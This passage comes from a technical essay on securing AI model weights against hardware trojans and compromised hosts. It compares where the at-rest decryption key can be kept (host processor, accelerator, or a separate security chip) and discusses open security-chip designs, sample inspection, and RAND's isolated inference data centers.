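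*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes combining PUFs with circuits that compute inside memory, so that a model runs correctly only on one particular chip. It also describes burning the weights permanently into a chip. A model stored this way needs no at-rest key while it runs, but the foundry would have to receive the weights as part of the chip's design. This seems a poor choice for an owner who doesn't trust the foundry.

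Working keys go into registers or small memories, and the hardware design determines what can read them. In a well-designed key slot, firmware can use a key but can't read it. It issues an instruction such as "decrypt this block with slot 3", and dedicated wires carry the key from the slot to the AES circuit. This slot design is meant to prevent attacks like Shen and Qin's, in which firmware read out the root seed of AMD's processors.

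Key slots also restore the protection that a model's large size gives against a software attacker. Someone who takes over the firmware can still make the chip decrypt the whole model, but must then copy out the decrypted weights instead of a 32-byte key.

A hardware trojan can avoid this restriction by connecting to the wires between the slot and the AES circuit. The slot still helps defenders because it narrows what they have to check. They have to show that the key's 256 bits go to the AES circuit and nowhere else, which is much easier than checking an entire processor.

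### Keeping the key in the host processor

On an H100 server, the at-rest key goes to the confidential virtual machine on the host processor. Any software there with enough privileges can read it, including the operating system and drivers. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies published since 2022 on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. Firmware updates can fix many of these flaws, but their number suggests that it is difficult to keep a secret on a general-purpose processor.

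A trojan in the host processor would gain both the key that encrypts the stored weights and the decrypted weights. It would also be well placed to send the key out, because the virtual machine that handles the key may be the one that handles users' requests and the model's answers.

Owners with the strictest requirements may unintentionally expose the key to a hardware trojan for longer. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key-management service to run inside the TEE, which generates the at-rest key and never releases it. This prevents a cloud administrator from getting the key by editing a policy, but it also keeps the key in the processor for as long as the service runs, instead of only during loading.

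The key may also come from that processor's random-number generator, so a sabotaged generator could make the key predictable. An owner can prevent this by mixing in random numbers from a device made by another company before the TEE creates the key.

### Keeping the key in the accelerator

Sending the key straight to the accelerator gives the host no access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the host in this arrangement as a router that passes along encrypted data it can't read. The host processor therefore doesn't need a TEE.

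*Tessera* (2026) gives a detailed design for small accelerators that share memory with an ordinary processor. The developer encrypts each model with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key with the chip's public key and ties it to an approved application. A secure enclave, a separate protected part of the chip, holds the matching private key in fuses. The enclave checks the application, recovers the model's key and loads it directly into the decryption circuit's registers over wires the main processor can't access.

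This is good protection against malicious software, but a trojan could still target either the model's key or the private key in the fuses, which in this design decrypts model keys as well as identifying the chip. A thief who obtained the private key could decrypt every model key ever encrypted for that chip, including those in deliveries he recorded years before. He wouldn't need to request keys from a key-release service, as he would with a forged attestation. Tessera uses RSA, an older type of public-key encryption. A thief can reconstruct a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one of its two 1,024-bit prime factors, which a trojan could send in 17 minutes at one bit per second. Agreeing on a fresh secret for each delivery limits the damage, because the permanent key is then used only for signing.

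Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator to protect itself without relying on the host. It should block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring that access. Blackwell doesn't yet do this, they note, because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the host processor. They mention Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the host processor is not a trusted component. They urge AI developers to talk to chip companies while a new accelerator is still being designed, because these features take years to add.

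Keeping the key in the accelerator makes sense if the main worry is a hacked host. For most owners it should be, since attackers often break into servers and nobody has publicly reported a key-stealing trojan in an accelerator. But this choice would give such a trojan access to the at-rest key, which the H100's design keeps out of the accelerator. The owner also can't easily replace the company that makes the accelerator.

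### Keeping the key in a separate chip

A separate security chip can be small and slow, so it can be made with an older process, and the owner can choose among many suppliers. An accelerator needs one of the most advanced manufacturing processes, which very few foundries offer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that America's Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip manufacturers for the government, could be useful for some components if the government cooperates. Using the program is more realistic for a security chip than for a GPU.

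The advantage of a separate security chip depends on what it does with the key. If it sends the key to the host processor or accelerator, a trojan in the receiving chip can still copy it. Someone with physical access might also be able to read it from the wires between the two chips, a weakness that Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged in their IPU prototype.

It would be better for the security chip to decrypt the model file itself. Existing hardware security modules keep their keys inside, but they are built for short messages, so owners normally use them to unwrap a key and then decrypt the model elsewhere. Nothing fundamental prevents a security chip from decrypting the whole model. An AES circuit that finishes one 16-byte block per cycle, at a billion cycles per second, decrypts 16 gigabytes per second, so it could decrypt a 1.56-terabyte model in 98 seconds. The circuit is tiny by the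 standards of an AI server, though the memory and connections around it would have to match that speed.

The security chip would then re-encrypt the weights for the accelerator under a session key, as the host processor does on an H100 server. A trojan in the accelerator would be no more useful than it is now, because it could leak only session secrets, and the thief would still need a recording of the link. A trojan in the host processor would be almost useless to the thief, provided the host only passed along encrypted data. The remaining danger is a trojan in the security chip, which could leak the at-rest key or the identity key the chip uses to request it.

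A key-stealing trojan would be easier to detect in a separate security chip than in an accelerator. Becker and colleagues estimate that, for a security chip with a million gates, comparing its power use with that of a clean chip could reveal trojans larger than about 100 gates. On an H100, the same test would miss trojans of several million transistors. On either chip, it would miss the 50-gate trojan that Lin and colleagues designed, so the test alone isn't enough.

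A thief can also receive a trojan's signal more easily from a quiet chip, because much less noise hides it. But an owner can shield and filter the power supply of one small chip far more easily than that of a 700-watt accelerator.

| Where the at-rest key goes | Who makes the part | What else can read the key | What a trojan there would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Intel or AMD, or NVIDIA in a Vera Rubin rack | Privileged software in the confidential virtual machine | The at-rest key and the readable weights |
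| Accelerator | The accelerator company | Ideally nothing outside the decryption circuit | The at-rest key and the readable weights |
| Separate chip that hands over the key | A supplier the owner chooses | The receiving chip, and anyone who taps an unprotected connection | The at-rest key, which a trojan in the receiving chip would gain too |
| Separate chip that decrypts the file | A supplier the owner chooses | Ideally nothing outside the decryption circuit | The at-rest key and the weights as they pass through |

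There is some demand for this kind of hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for protecting weights eighth in importance among priorities for AI security, and confidential computing fourth. A module that contained both the decryption circuit and the accelerator would also enclose the link between them, making traffic on that link much harder to record, but it would be a far bigger project than a security chip.

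### What an open design proves

Several projects publish the designs of security circuits, which helps owners understand the chips they rely on. OpenTitan, which Google started with the British nonprofit lowRISC, is a design for a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block that companies build into larger processors to check firmware and prove the device's identity. Both have hardware paths that deliver keys to encryption circuits without exposing them to firmware.

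OCP LOCK extends Caliptra to storage drives. Caliptra prepares the keys that encrypt a drive's contents and passes them to the drive's encryption circuit, so the drive's firmware never has access to them. This helps against thieves who exploit bugs in drives or pick up discarded ones. It adds a layer of encryption around the encrypted model but doesn't replace the key that encrypts the model at rest.

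Outsiders can examine an open design for mistakes, trace every path a key can take, and prove that certain leaks are impossible in the design as written. A trojan that a dishonest engineer adds to the published files has to go undetected by these checks. Nobody outside NVIDIA can check the security processors in an H100 this way.

But the chip the owner buys may differ from the published design. The foundry could add a trojan to the finished layout, as Perez and Pagliarini did in little more than an hour of computer time. A company that builds Caliptra into its own chip also has to supply some parts itself, including the fuses and the physical source of random noise. The doping trojan designed by Becker and colleagues attacks a random-number generator. Such a trojan could make every key Caliptra uses predictable, even if the open part of the design were flawless. The rest of the processor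 is usually closed as well.

Openness does make physical inspection more useful, because inspectors have something to compare the silicon with. They still need the layout that went to the foundry, which manufacturers often keep secret. Inspection of this type also destroys the chip, so an owner can check only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain the trojan, the chance that a sample of n misses it is

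(1 − f)ⁿ

If every chip contains the trojan, inspectors need to open only one to find it, provided they recognize what they see. If only 1% of the chips have it, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it about 5% of the time. Security chips are cheap enough to destroy in those numbers, but an owner would hesitate to destroy 300 accelerators.

### A trojan that reads the weights

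Moving the at-rest key out of the accelerator doesn't stop a trojan there from sending out the decrypted weights, and no other arrangement of keys can either. But it does mean the trojan needs enough bandwidth to send the whole model instead of just the key.

To leak 1.56 terabytes in a year, the trojans would have to send about 400 kilobits per second. If the model is spread over 20 GPUs, each would have to send 20 kilobits per second continuously, and the thief would have to receive all 20 signals. The roughly 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved would reduce the rate to 1.2 kilobits per second per GPU. But a small hidden circuit could hardly do this compression, because it involves processing the entire model.

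Keeping short secrets off the accelerator therefore makes a leak from it much easier to detect. An owner can realistically hope to detect a chip that transmits thousands of bits per second all year, but may not be able to detect one that transmits 256 bits once. Session secrets are a partial exception, because they are short and the accelerator needs them. The owner can address this by making the link between the decryption chip and the accelerator hard to record.

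### RAND's inference data center

The most ambitious recent design, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), tries to control every way out of the building. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models. Each facility would be divided into strictly separated parts that communicate through one-way connections, called data diodes, and mathematically verified protocols. RAND wants the critical components to have as few features as possible, and to apply formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a design, from the first concept down to the circuit.

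A data diode is a device that can physically carry data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) contrasts it with a firewall, whose rules an attacker can change by exploiting a flaw in its software. It also explains that if no information can leave a system, its contents stay confidential even when an attacker controls everything inside. Blocking all outgoing data would stop a trojan in any of the chips from leaking the key, as long as the signal couldn't get out by radio, through the power supply or in some other way around the diode.

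An inference center can't be sealed that completely, because it has to receive queries and send back answers. A diode on the outgoing path doesn't stop a key hidden in an answer. Verified protocols can force outgoing messages into a fixed format, but the wording of ordinary text can still vary, which leaves some room to hide a key.

RAND's summary of the design lists weights, algorithms and users' data as the things to protect, but not encryption keys. Strict separation still suggests that the chip holding the at-rest key shouldn't be able to influence any data that leaves. An H100 server can easily break this rule, since the same virtual machine may both decrypt the weights and pass on the answers. A center could instead load the model with one machine and handle users with another. A diode between the loading machine and the accelerators would let weights in and nothing back.

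The loading machine should also be needed only rarely, since RAND expects these centers to run fixed software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-management service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. If a center loads a model only every few months, the owner could also disconnect the security chip's power between loads, which would give a trojan in the chip only a few minutes to send anything. At one bit per second, it could still leak 256 bits in that time, so the owner would need to watch the chip closely while it was on.

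RAND says proven technologies are enough to build such a center now, and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. It considers the design unsuitable for most uses because of its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company with millions of customers would have to use less isolated servers, where the choice of which chip receives the key matters more.
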